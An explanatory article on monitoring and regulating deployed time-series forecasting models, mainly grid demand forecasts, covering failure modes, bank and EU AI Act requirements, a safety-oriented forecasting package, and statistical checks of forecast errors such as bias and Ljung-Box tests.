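# Safeguards for deployed time-series forecasting models in energy, transport, finance and environmental monitoring

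## What a deployed forecasting model does and how it goes wrong

A time-series forecasting model uses measurements recorded over time, such as hourly electricity demand, to estimate future values. *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes forecasting from other predictive software partly by its use of past observations of the quantity being predicted. A model may also use other inputs, such as the weather. It is deployed once people or machines routinely act on its output.

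*Forecasting*, an encyclopedic review by Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), covers applications including electricity load, aviation, road traffic, air quality, floods and financial markets. A grid operator uses a demand forecast to decide how much spare generating capacity to hold. An automated car forecasts where a pedestrian will be in the next few seconds and brakes or drives on accordingly. A bank forecasts how much its trading portfolio could lose on a bad day and holds capital to match. A flood agency forecasts a river's level to decide whether to warn the town downstream.

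Few researchers study failures in these systems. Rostami-Tabar and colleagues, who interviewed 21 experts, tentatively suggest that this is because forecasts mostly stay inside the organisation that made them, and because they usually concern totals, which spreads any harm thinly over many people.

### From data feed to decision

Consider a grid operator, invented for illustration, that forecasts each day's peak demand one day ahead. A data feed delivers recent metered demand, the weather forecast and the calendar. The model turns these into a number near 10,000 MW. Staff then schedule power stations to meet that demand and buy reserve: plant or batteries that stand ready, for a fee, in case demand comes in higher. The next day demand peaks at, say, 10,150 MW. The forecast error is the observed value minus the forecast,

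e = y − ŷ = 10,150 − 10,000 = +150 MW,

so a positive error means that the forecast was too low. The term applies to data that the model was not fitted to; on the fitting data, statisticians call the same difference a residual.

The invented operator's errors are independent from day to day and follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 200 MW. The average size of an error is therefore about 160 MW, or 1.6% of demand. PJM, a large grid operator in the eastern United States, had an error rate of 1.17% for hourly peaks in November 2025, according to RTO Insider, so the invented figure is in a realistic range.

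How far ahead a forecast must look depends on the decision it supports. *Reliable Grid Forecasting* (2026) pairs one-hour forecasts with real-time dispatch (the instructions for how much each plant should produce), four-to-six-hour forecasts with choosing which power stations to start, and 12-to-24-hour forecasts with the day-ahead market. *Adaptive Calibration of Day-Ahead Flexibility Reserve Requirements Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a delay in learning from day-ahead errors. The operator fixes the reserve for every hour of Monday before observing anything that happens on Monday. By the time Monday's outcomes are in, the deadline for Tuesday's schedule has passed, so Wednesday's is the first schedule the operator can improve using Monday's errors.

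### Three forms of forecast

A point forecast is a single number, such as 10,000 MW, and doesn't show how much reserve to buy. The operator pays for idle plant if the forecast is too high, but may have to disconnect customers if it is too low and reserves run out. *Reliable Grid Forecasting* therefore also scores models by the extra capacity needed to cover 99.5% of their under-forecasts. It cautions that a model can improve this score by inflating every forecast, so the score means little without a check for bias.

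A quantile forecast is a value that the outcome should stay below with a stated probability. Two quantiles make a prediction interval, a range that should contain the outcome at a stated rate. For the invented operator, the 5% and 95% quantiles lie 1.645 standard deviations on either side of the point forecast. That distance is 1.645 × 200 = 329 MW, so the 90% interval runs from 9,671 to 10,329 MW. An outcome outside the interval is a miss, and misses should occur on about 10% of days.

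According to *Curtail Renewables to Enhance Flexibility* (2026), California's grid operator uses upper and lower quantiles of past forecast errors to set the reserve it holds against rapid swings, and updates the calculation daily. A margin based on forecast quantiles can also widen when conditions are difficult, unlike a fixed percentage margin. In *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (2026), the model's 90th percentile for PJM averaged 8.3% above its median during heatwaves, while error statistics from normal conditions would have implied a margin of only 5.1%.

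A full probability forecast gives the whole distribution, from which a user can read any quantile. This matters when several uncertain quantities combine. *Source-Agnostic Sizing of Flexibility Reserves* (2026) builds separate error distributions for demand, wind and solar output, each dependent on current conditions. It merges them into one distribution for net load (demand minus wind and solar output) and derives the upward and downward reserve from that. An operator can then trace a large reserve requirement to its source, such as an uncertain wind forecast.

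### Kinds of failure

A sound model can still produce bad forecasts when its data is wrong. On 19 August 2025, a software update at a single forecast vendor set the forecasts of 34 Australian wind and solar plants to zero from 11:45 to 12:15 (McArdle, 2025, *AEMO declares Scheduling Error*, citing the declaration by the Australian Energy Market Operator, AEMO). The dispatch system accepted the zeros and gave the plants targets of 0 MW. Many kept generating, which left a surplus of about 1,550 MW and pushed the grid's frequency above 50.15 Hz, the top of its normal band. Past forecast errors gave no warning of this, but a check on the input data could have caught it, because it is unusual for dozens of plants to drop to zero together at midday.

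Other bad inputs look more plausible. AEMO's *Affected Dispatch Interval Report* (2025) describes how the reading of power drawn by one facility at Kwinana, Western Australia, stuck at a constant value and corrupted demand forecasts. The affected period lasted nearly 39 hours, from the morning of 4 April to late on 5 April 2025. A bad input can also be someone else's forecast. Ava Community Energy, a Californian power supplier, typically forecasts demand a day ahead to within 3%. It found its forecasts less accurate than usual during the rotating outages of August 2020, and traced the problem to the weather forecasts it used as inputs.

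Drift is a change over time in the inputs, or in how the outcome depends on them, that makes the fitted model out of date. Suppose that new data centres open in the invented operator's territory. (AEMO expects rapid growth in large new loads, led by data centres, in its *2026 General Power System Risk Review Report* (2026).) Demand is now higher than it was in the data used to fit the model, for days with the same temperature and place in the calendar. The forecasts are therefore 100 MW too low on average, while the spread of the errors is unchanged. Demand exceeds the top of the 90% interval on roughly one day in eight, up from one in twenty.

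Gradual drift shows up in past errors, often before anything serious happens, because reserves cover the early shortfalls. But it is too faint to identify from a single day's error, since the error was above +100 MW on 31% of days even before the data centres opened.

A sudden break in a time series is obvious afterwards but can't be seen in the earlier data. Melbourne's first COVID-19 lockdown began on 23 March 2020 and changed how much electricity the city's buildings used. Prabowo, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating Out-of-Distribution Electricity Load Forecasting during COVID-19*, trained models on the first three months of data from 13 groups of buildings, then either froze them or updated them after each new hourly reading. The frozen models forecast poorly during the lockdowns, while the updated models were more accurate then than in the months before. In the building complex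 plotted in the paper, demand did not fully return to its old pattern once restrictions ended, so an operator who waited out the lockdowns without updating the model would still have had a faulty one.

Rare extremes are harder still, because the model may be correct for every day it has been trained or run on. An event with a 1-in-20 chance of occurring in any year is missing from a ten-year training record about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). The operator can then learn almost nothing about the model's accuracy in such an event from its accuracy on ordinary days, and past errors don't reveal the problem. PJM's forecasts were very accurate in November but had relatively high errors during a late-January winter storm.

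A forecast can also be right on average but wrong about its uncertainty. Suppose that the invented operator's errors keep a mean of zero but their standard deviation grows from 200 to 300 MW. A check for bias would not detect this change, but the interval of plus or minus 329 MW would now contain only 73% of outcomes instead of 90%, and reserves sized from it would run short far more often. Counting the outcomes that fall outside the interval would reveal the problem quickly. The same method could take years to show that a quantile is badly wrong if demand should exceed it only once in a thousand days.

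The last kind of failure occurs when a forecast changes the outcome it predicts, which researchers call performativity. Texas bills large electricity users partly on their consumption when demand across the whole system peaks. *Gaming on Coincident Peak Shaving* (2025) estimates these payments at $5.6 billion for 2023, so users have a strong reason to switch machines off whenever a peak looks likely. Firms now sell alerts of likely peak hours, and *Modeling Coincident Peak Pricing in Electricity Markets* (2026) warns that users who rely on the same alerts may respond at the same time. If they do, the forecast peak shrinks or never comes. This is recorded as an over-forecast, although the forecast may have been right about what would have happened without it.

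According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this problem made economic forecasting impossible. Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, replied in 1954 that one can in principle find a forecast equal to the outcome it brings about. That holds if people's reaction varies smoothly with the forecast. It can fail otherwise, as an example in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows. People take precautions only if the forecast probability of an event is above one half, and the event happens only if they take none. Any forecast above one half makes the true probability 0, and any other forecast makes it 1, so no forecast is correct. The proposed solution is to issue one forecast for each course of action. In this example, the event is certain without precautions and impossible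 with them, and both forecasts are correct whatever people do. A grid operator could likewise forecast peak demand with and without customers cutting their use, but it could check only the forecast that matched what customers did.

### When outcomes arrive late

Any check based on forecast errors has to wait for outcomes. If each outcome arrives L days after the event, and the check needs n daily outcomes to distinguish a fault from chance, the detection delay (the time from the start of the fault to the alarm) is roughly L + n days. The operator keeps making decisions with the faulty model during this delay. For power grids, L is a day or less. In fraud detection, the true outcome becomes known 30 to 180 days after the decision, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026).

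*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) measures how much later an alarm detects a model's decline when outcomes arrive late. Its model is a classifier, which sorts cases into categories, but delay affects forecasting models in the same way. As conditions drifted, the classifier's precision (the share of its positive predictions that were correct) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. When outcomes were available immediately, an alarm set for a 5% drop went off shortly after the decline began. When outcomes arrived a week late, the alarm lagged by several steps of about 1.7 days each. With delays of months to years, which are realistic for mental-health outcomes, it never went off within the simulation.

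Before outcomes arrive, a monitor can check the inputs, which are available immediately. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) tested this on about 590,000 card transactions, injecting artificial drift and withholding outcomes for 30 to 180 days. Monitoring without outcomes caught every case in which the inputs had shifted, but none in which only their relation to fraud had changed. No other statistic would have helped in those cases, because the data available to the monitor had not changed. The invented operator has the same problem if nothing in the feed records the data centres. Temperatures and weekdays look the same as before, and only the demand readings can reveal the error.

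Input monitoring also raises false alarms. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, monitors on 22 input features gave sporadic alerts before any drift had begun and no reliable signal afterwards. Another shortcut is to estimate a model's accuracy from its own stated probabilities. Solozobov points out that this works only while those probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies, and that drift spoils that calibration. The estimate tends to be too high when accuracy is falling.

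When the outcomes being forecast are years away, only an audit of the data can reveal errors early. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which assesses whether the continent will have enough power, overstated the supply risk in one region, and Utility Dive reports that the cause was a "data mismatch". Reanalysis with corrected data revealed the error long before an actual shortage or surplus could have.

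### The monitoring cycle

Monitoring a deployed forecast is a cycle of five steps: check, alarm, diagnose, correct and verify. The Australian incident of August 2025 went through all five quickly. The bad forecasts began at 11:45, and the grid's frequency left its normal band at 11:52. The alarm was in effect this frequency deviation, so it came after the harm had started. The vendor identified the error and withdrew all its forecasts, and AEMO's systems automatically reverted to AEMO's own forecasts, the fallback for when the main forecast isn't trusted. The frequency settled back into its band after about 19 minutes, according to the AEMO report reproduced in WattClarity's *AEMO frequency monitoring report provides some details of frequency event* (2025). AEMO kept the vendor's forecasts out of use until it was satisfied that the heightened risk had passed.

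The invented operator sees only one outcome a day, so everything happens more slowly. Each day it compares yesterday's peak with the forecast, and an alarm goes off if the accumulated error passes a limit fixed in advance. Diagnosis matters because new data centres, a faulty meter, or a weather feed that runs too cool in summer could each produce the same +100 MW error. If the cause is the weather feed and the operator adds 100 MW to every forecast, the forecasts will be too high as soon as someone repairs the feed. If the cause is the data centres, the same adjustment is a reasonable recalibration, which corrects the output without changing the model. The operator could instead retrain the model on newer data once enough days with the new demand have accumulated. Either way, the operator verifies the fix by watching whether the errors centre on zero again over the following days.

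## What regulators, standards and model developers recommend

Regulators, standards bodies and software developers generally recommend that operators of forecasting models compare forecasts with outcomes before and after deployment, and correct or withdraw a model that no longer works. They differ on who must comply and how precise the requirements are, and most let the operator decide how much error is acceptable.

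### Guidance for US banks

Three US bank regulators issued joint guidance on models on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) replaced its 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. It covers any complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates, such as a model that forecasts trading losses, but excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic.

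Validation has three parts under the guidance. A review of conceptual soundness examines the model's design, assumptions and choice of data. If this banking guidance applied to the invented grid operator, the review could reveal, before any error occurred, that the model had no input reflecting new data centres. Outcomes analysis compares the model's output with what then happened, for example by backtesting, and would detect the resulting average error of +100 MW. Ongoing monitoring covers changes in products, clients or markets that might make the model less suitable. The grid operator would track large new customers applying for a connection.

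If outcomes analysis reveals persistent errors beyond the bank's own performance thresholds, "model adjustment, recalibration, or redevelopment may be warranted". Bankers often use "recalibration" to mean re-estimating a model's parameters, which is closer to retraining than to correcting the output. The regulators don't say what the thresholds should be or which remedy to try first. Under SR 11-7, banks were to review each model at least once a year, but the regulators no longer set a fixed timetable, and the frequency now depends on the model's purpose, the available data and how often the model changes.

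The effort should also match how material the model is. A model is more material if it affects a larger portfolio, or if the bank uses it to meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk. For an immaterial model, the bank may only need to list it, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. A bank that urgently needs a model can use it before validating it, if the bank tells the people concerned about the model's limitations and adds controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring.

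The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, though it may also apply to smaller banks that depend heavily on complex models. They exclude generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy) as "novel and rapidly evolving", but include other AI models. They don't define generative AI, so it is unclear whether the exclusion covers a forecasting model such as Amazon's Chronos, which uses a language-model architecture to generate possible future values. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three regulators, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the regulators would soon ask for information on how banks use AI, including the excluded kinds.

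The guidance has little direct force. The regulators state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although in a footnote they reserve the power to act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. They therefore wouldn't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance by never backtesting a model, but could still act if the neglect amounted to an unsafe practice. Bank capital rules are stricter about forecasts of trading losses. The Basel framework sorts these models into zones by their number of exceptions, which are days when the actual loss exceeds the forecast.

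Two parts of the guidance would be useful well beyond banking. Under the guidance, banks should validate and monitor the models and data they buy, even if the vendor keeps its code secret. They should also assess risk across models that share data or assumptions, because one fault can affect them all. A vendor error of this kind caused Australia's August 2025 incident, and checking each plant's model separately would have missed the shared dependence.

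### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding, and providers that breach its requirements for high-risk systems face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A provider is an organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A grid operator that builds its own forecasting model could count as a provider.

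Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage risks throughout the system's life and to test it against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen beforehand. Article 15 requires the system to be appropriately accurate and robust, and the provider to declare its accuracy in the instructions for use. Backup or fail-safe plans are one way to make a system robust. If the system keeps learning after release, the provider must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs affect later inputs. This could matter for a demand model whose published forecasts help to reduce peaks, because the model then learns from the reduced peaks. Article 72 requires the provider to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use.

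None of these articles contains a figure for accuracy, coverage or detection delay. Technical standards are supposed to supply some of the detail. A provider that follows an officially published standard can presume it complies with the matching requirement. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

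These delays are one reason why the EU postponed the duties. Its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, moved the start for critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems in regulated products, such as lifts, have until 2 August 2028. The postponement covers the sections of the Act that define high-risk systems and set their requirements, including Articles 9 and 15. It does not cover Article 72, which is in another chapter, but that article has no practical effect on a system until the Act classes the system as high-risk. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for critical infrastructure start.

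Many existing models will be exempt for longer. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, the Act won't apply to infrastructure systems already in use before December 2027 unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030 even without such changes. The July regulation's recital on this grace period doesn't specify whether routine retraining counts as a significant change, which matters for forecasting models because operators may retrain them every week.

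### Whether a load forecast is a safety component

The EU AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A forecast of electricity demand clearly helps to run the supply, but it is much more doubtful whether the forecast is a safety component.

Bartz-Beielstein and Bartz (2026), in *Time-Series Forecasting in Safety-Critical Environments*, designed a forecasting package, spotforecast2-safe, for high-risk uses and assume that load forecasting is the typical case. A few weeks later, the European Commission took the opposite view in its draft examples of systems that are not high-risk. One example is a system that forecasts energy demand to optimise the grid, which the Commission excludes because other systems handle the core safety functions. Another forecasts grid imbalances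 over intervals of, say, 15 minutes. The Commission accepts that a fault in this forecast could mislead market players, affect grid stability and disrupt supply, but finds no direct link between the system and potential harm.

By contrast, a system that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water is a safety component. The classification therefore depends heavily on the forecast's purpose. A forecast can fall outside the high-risk category even if its errors could cause serious harm. The examples don't always separate the categories clearly. A system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution or shutdowns is high-risk, while one that flags anomalies for a human operator to check is not.

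The July regulation mostly strengthens the Commission's position. Under it, a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, and the recitals exclude systems that solely optimise performance. But an alternative test in the definition covers any component whose failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". A demand forecast could conceivably meet that test, particularly if the operator sizes its reserve directly from the forecast's upper quantile. A forecast that is too low then also makes the reserve too small, so the reserve is not an independent safeguard.

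According to McCann FitzGerald's summary of the draft, the organisation using the system must also be a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive, so the same forecasting model could be high-risk at one company and unregulated at another. The introduction to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. For now, the invented operator's demand forecast probably falls outside Articles 9, 15 and 72.

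### Rules for electricity and weather forecasts

North American grid operators must follow the reliability standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which set numerical limits on the state of the grid. Under standard BAL-001, for example, the gap between an operator's supply and demand may not exceed a set limit for more than 30 consecutive minutes. Operators must also use load forecasts in their next-day planning, but the standards do not set a required accuracy, so an operator with a poor forecast can comply by holding more reserve.

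Standard MOD-031 comes closest to a verification rule. It lets planning bodies ask utilities how the previous year's peak demand compared with the forecast, after adjusting for weather and for customers whose use the utility can control. Utilities may also have to explain how they changed their methods as a result. This is a sensible check on long-range planning, but it is far too slow for a daily forecast. The invented operator's 100 MW bias is only half the standard deviation of its daily errors, so the operator would learn almost nothing about the bias from one comparison a year. After severe winter storms, US investigators made more specific recommendations about forecasting.

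The World Meteorological Organization, by contrast, prescribes tests but sets no pass mark. Its manual for forecasting centres lists standard scores, including the mean error and the root mean square error, which gives large errors extra weight. For probability forecasts, centres also check how well the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Centres that run global weather models calculate the scores in the same way and send them to a lead centre for comparison. If one centre's forecasts get worse while the others' don't, the comparison should show it without a fixed threshold. Grid operators would find this harder to copy, because each forecasts a different demand series and some series are much harder to predict than others.

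### A forecasting package built around the rules

Bartz-Beielstein and Bartz built their package because standard forecasting libraries leave the operator to assemble all the evidence for an audit. They put as much of this evidence as they could into the software, following four rules for its code:

- **No dead code.** A test or a working example must reach every function and branch.
- **Deterministic processing.** The same input must produce exactly the same output, down to the last bit.
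- **Fail-safe handling.** Invalid input must stop the program with an error.
- **Few dependencies.** The package may not use certain outside libraries, which reduces the amount of code that could contain security flaws.

Determinism helps with diagnosis because an engineer can rerun last Tuesday's forecast and know that any difference comes from the data or settings. It does not affect accuracy. If new data centres make the invented operator's forecasts 100 MW too low, rerunning a deterministic model with the same data and settings will give the same error.

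The fail-safe rule mainly concerns missing data. Bartz-Beielstein and Bartz give the example of a weather service that supplies no temperature for 03:00. Many libraries would fill the gap with a value between those for 02:00 and 04:00, and the grid's dispatcher would receive a normal-looking forecast. Their package is supposed to stop and force a choice between switching to a fallback model, marking the hour as invalid, and deliberately filling the gap and recording it. Their code sample doesn't quite match the example, because the function shown raises an error only if values are still missing after interpolation, which would normally fill a single missing hour between two good readings. But TH Köln's *Model/Method Card*, which documents version 28.0.0 of the package, describes a separate check that rejects any gap in inputs such as temperature before the model makes a forecast.

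Refusing missing data would not have prevented either of the Australian data failures described earlier, because the zeros sent for the wind and solar plants and the stuck reading at Kwinana were all valid numbers. An operator would also need plausibility checks, such as an alarm for a reading that hasn't changed for hours. The model card recommends watching for out-of-range values but leaves whoever deploys the package to set the ranges.

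The ban on certain libraries also rules out deep learning, because it covers PyTorch and TensorFlow, the usual tools for it. Bartz-Beielstein and Bartz argue that deep-learning software changes too quickly for long-term reproducibility, and they want a model to remain auditable for the 20 to 40 years an industrial plant may operate. They instead use LightGBM and XGBoost, which combine many small decision trees and have performed well in forecasting competitions. An operator whose neural network is clearly more accurate would give up some reserve savings or some safety margin, depending on the application, in exchange for easier auditing.

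A more serious gap is that the package produces only point forecasts. According to the model card, it doesn't natively quantify or calibrate uncertainty, so users must add any prediction intervals they need. The invented operator could not size its reserve from the package's output alone. The ban on deep learning doesn't explain this gap, because LightGBM can produce quantile forecasts.

The April paper describes calculating intervals by repeatedly drawing from the model's residuals and adding them to the point forecast. But residuals are usually smaller than errors on new data. Suppose the invented operator's residuals have a standard deviation of 150 MW, and its errors on new data have a standard deviation of 200 MW. A nominal 90% interval built from the residuals would be reproducible, but it would extend 1.645 × 150 = 247 MW on either side of the forecast and contain only 78% of outcomes.

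The model card advises operators to monitor the quality of incoming data, look for drift in inputs and outcomes, and compare the forecast error with that of a simple baseline. By default, the model is due for a refit every seven days. If a monitored measure crosses a threshold, the operator can retrain the model, fall back to a seasonal baseline or the last version known to work, and alert the responsible team. The card gives no values for the thresholds, which "are owned by the integrator", the organisation that builds the package into a working system.

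That organisation must also check that the package's own safeguards are still in place. In April, Bartz-Beielstein and Bartz described automatic tests on a hosted service and cryptographically signed releases, which let users confirm where the software came from. Both were gone by version 28.0.0, and the maintainers now run the tests on their own workstation. According to the card, auditors who want independent verification should run the tests themselves.

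### Leaving the threshold to the operator

Machine-learning researchers usually give much briefer advice. The International Conference on Machine Learning has required impact statements in its papers since 2024, but accepts a stock sentence when the work raises no unusual concerns. A forecasting paper's statement may go further and recommend monitoring, calibrated uncertainty or human oversight in a sentence or two. This can point a reader towards the right kind of safeguard, but it doesn't give enough detail to build one.

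The threshold can matter as much as the test. Suppose the invented operator averages its last 30 daily errors and raises an alarm if the average is more than 50 MW from zero. The average of 30 independent errors has a standard deviation of 200/√30 ≈ 37 MW, so a sound model would set off the alarm in about 17% of checks, and a model whose forecasts are 100 MW too low would do so in about 91%. Raising the limit to 100 MW cuts false alarms to 0.6% of checks, but each check would then have only a 50% chance of catching the faulty model. A bank could adopt either limit as its "performance threshold" under the US guidance. Article 9 requires thresholds that suit the system's purpose, but an operator could justify the 50 MW limit by the cost of a blackout, or the 100 MW limit by the cost of investigating false alarms.

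Outsiders may never learn which limit an operator chose. The interview study by Rostami-Tabar and colleagues suggested that forecasts mostly stay in-house, and records of their errors probably do too. A limit on the error in total demand also doesn't account for who loses power when reserves run out. Disconnecting 100 MW of homes and hospitals is much worse than disconnecting 100 MW of factories that have agreed to switch off.

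## Checking past forecast errors for bias and leftover patterns

If a model makes full use of its data, nothing known at the time of a forecast helps predict the forecast's error. Retrospective checks search stored errors for predictable patterns, and different patterns suggest different faults. Daily alarms use the same errors but need stricter limits because they test so often.

### Average error

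Suppose that 30 days after the data centres open, the operator finds a mean error of +100 MW. The standard error (the standard deviation of such an average) is about 37 MW, as before, so the mean is 2.7 standard errors from zero. A sound model would produce a mean error at least that far from zero, in either direction, only about 0.6% of the time, so the operator can be fairly confident that the forecasts are too low.

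Another 30 days with the same fault, however, might give a mean forecast error of 60 or 140 MW. A test at the 5% level flags only means more than 72 MW from zero, so it would catch this fault about 78% of the time.

Checking the prediction intervals is much less informative over the same 30 days. The 90% interval now covers about 86% of outcomes, so the operator should expect 4.3 misses instead of 3. That difference is hard to detect, because a sound model has five or more misses in 18% of 30-day periods. An alarm set at seven misses, the lowest threshold that keeps false alarms under 5%, would catch the faulty model only 12% of the time. Counting misses also ignores the size and direction of each error, so a run of 250 MW shortfalls inside the interval would count as no misses.

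A mean error far from zero suggests that the level of the series has changed, that an input is biased or that the model lacks an input. *Physics-informed machine learning* (2025) examines 35,040 half-hourly residuals from a model of electricity demand. Their mean was −0.14 GW, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.16 to −0.12 GW. The paper concludes that something other than temperature and the calendar was affecting demand, though only moderately. The bias was less than a tenth of the residuals' standard deviation of 1.6 GW, and with this much data a test can detect a bias too small to matter.

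That confidence interval is also too narrow, because it was calculated as if the residuals were independent, and the same paper shows that they were not. If each residual had a correlation of 0.98 with the one before, for example, the 35,040 residuals would carry about as much information on the mean as 350 independent ones, and the corrected interval would include zero.

### Autocorrelation

The autocorrelation at lag k, r_k, is the correlation between errors k steps apart. If it is positive at lag one, then when yesterday's forecast was too low, today's will probably be too low as well. The model may be adapting too slowly or lack an input that changes slowly. Yohou's *Residual diagnostics*, the documentation for a forecasting library, attributes correlation at lag seven in daily data to a missed weekly pattern.

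Strong autocorrelation in the residuals can also mean that the model relies on a coincidence. OTexts' *7.3 Evaluating the regression model*, a chapter of an online textbook, predicts Australian air passenger numbers from rice production in Guinea. The regression explains 96% of the variation because both series rise over time, but its residuals are highly autocorrelated. Such a model may forecast reasonably well for a while and then stop working.

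Autocorrelation doesn't reveal a constant bias, because the calculation subtracts the mean error first. The invented operator's forecasts could be 100 MW too high on average, and their errors could still have no autocorrelation.

Testing many lags separately would cause false alarms. With 14 lags at the 5% level, a sound model has about a 51% chance of failing at least one. The Ljung-Box test combines the lags into a single statistic,

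Q = T(T + 2) × Σ r_k² / (T − k), summed over lags k = 1 to m,

where T is the number of errors and m the number of lags. If the errors are independent, Q approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom. Hyndman (2014), in *Thoughts on the Ljung-Box test*, explains that a test on residuals must subtract the number of fitted parameters from m. Errors on new data need no such deduction.

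Take 200 errors with a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.2. Testing that lag alone gives

Q = 200 × 202 × 0.2² / 199 ≈ 8.1,

well above the 5% limit of 3.84. The errors are almost certainly not independent, but the practical loss is small. If the operator added 0.2 times yesterday's error to each forecast, the variance of the errors would fall by 4% and their standard deviation from 200 to 196 MW.

Increasing m, the number of lags tested, can make the test miss a pattern at a single lag. Hyndman recommends 10 lags for non-seasonal data and two full cycles for seasonal data, which means 14 lags for daily data with a weekly pattern. With 14 lags, the limit rises to 23.7. Chance correlation at the other 13 lags would add about 13 to the Q of 8.1 on average, so the test would miss the same lag-one pattern about three times in four. The test can also reject too many sound models when the sample is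 small. In Hyndman's simulations with 10 lags and 50 errors, it rejected sound models about 6.5% of the time instead of 5%.

Checking forecast errors for autocorrelation at too few lags can miss a much stronger pattern at longer lags. *Signal Simplification Is Not Predictive Simplification* (Lian, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) forecast the volatility of five US shares and funds one hour ahead, with volatility measured over a rolling window of six hourly returns. Its main statistical model used the latest volatility reading and the averages of the last three and six readings. The model's errors had an average autocorrelation of only −0.02 at lag one, but −0.37 at lag six.

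With roughly 1,850 test errors per asset, those averages would give a Q of about 1.1 for lag one alone, which passes easily. Lag six would add more than 250, far above the limit of 12.6 for six lags. One plausible cause is the window used to measure volatility. A large price move raises measured volatility when it enters the window and lowers it when it drops out six readings later. Lian and colleagues list this among several possible causes and don't choose between them.

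### Forecasts made several steps ahead

The errors of forecasts made several steps ahead overlap, so even the best possible model will fail the Ljung-Box test if analysts apply it unchanged, which is a common mistake.

Day-ahead electricity forecasts can have this problem because forecasters often predict Tuesday's demand before Monday's data are complete, which puts the forecast two steps ahead of the latest complete data. Suppose half of each day's surprise in demand carries over to the next day. Tuesday's error is then Tuesday's own surprise plus half of Monday's, and Wednesday's error is Wednesday's surprise plus half of Tuesday's. Both contain Tuesday's surprise, which gives a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.5/(1 + 0.5²) = 0.4. With 200 errors, Q would be about 32, even though no model could have done better with the data available. Errors two days apart share no surprise, so they are uncorrelated.

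For a forecast h steps ahead, the errors of even the best possible forecast can be correlated up to lag h − 1. Statisticians have long known this for series whose average level and variability are stable. Wang and Hyndman (2024), in *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting*, derived a similar structure for series without this stability, with a remainder term that disappears if each value depends linearly on earlier ones. The errors of a sound week-ahead daily forecast may therefore be correlated up to lag six, but correlation at lag seven or beyond suggests that the model has missed something.

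The simplest remedy is to keep only every h-th error and run the usual test on those, though this shrinks the sample. The bias test also needs adjusting. If the invented operator's errors had this lag-one autocorrelation of 0.4, the standard error of the 30-day mean would be about 49 MW instead of 37, and a mean error of 100 MW would be barely significant at the 5% level.

### Changing variance

If the size of the errors varies over time, a fixed-width interval will be too wide in calm periods and too narrow in volatile ones. An analyst can compare the errors' standard deviation across periods, or plot the errors against the size of the forecast. If the errors grow with the forecast, OTexts suggests modelling the logarithm or square root of the series. *Improved multivariate portmanteau test* (2016) notes that Ljung-Box-type tests can also detect changing variance when applied to squared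 or absolute errors. A positive result means large errors cluster together, whatever their sign.

An interval's overall coverage can look fine even when the size of the errors varies with conditions. Suppose the operator's errors have a standard deviation of 150 MW on 74% of days and 300 MW on the other 26%, when the weather is difficult. The overall standard deviation is 200 MW, and an interval of plus or minus 329 MW contains about 91% of outcomes. However, it contains 97% of outcomes on easy days and only 73% on difficult ones, when the operator most needs the reserve.

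Thirty days are enough to detect a large, lasting change. If the standard deviation rose from 200 to 300 MW on all days, a test for increased variance at the 5% level would detect it about 92% of the time.

### Inputs, subgroups and horizons

Plotting errors against temperature, hour or any other variable shows where a model goes wrong. According to OTexts, a pattern against a variable already in the model suggests that the model assumes the wrong shape for that relationship, and a pattern against an unused variable suggests adding it.

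Electricity demand in Victoria, Australia, rises in both hot and cold weather, so Wang and Hyndman let the slope of their demand model change at 18°C. A single straight line would forecast too little demand at both extremes and too much in between. An analyst could find this pattern by plotting the residuals against temperature or averaging them within temperature bands. Checking their correlation with temperature would not reveal it on the fitting data, because least-squares regression forces the residuals to have zero correlation with every input.

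The same breakdown can help the invented operator find the cause of its bias. Data centres run day and night all year, so they should add about 100 MW to the errors in every temperature band. A weather feed that reports summer temperatures that are too low should cause large errors on hot days and almost none on mild ones.

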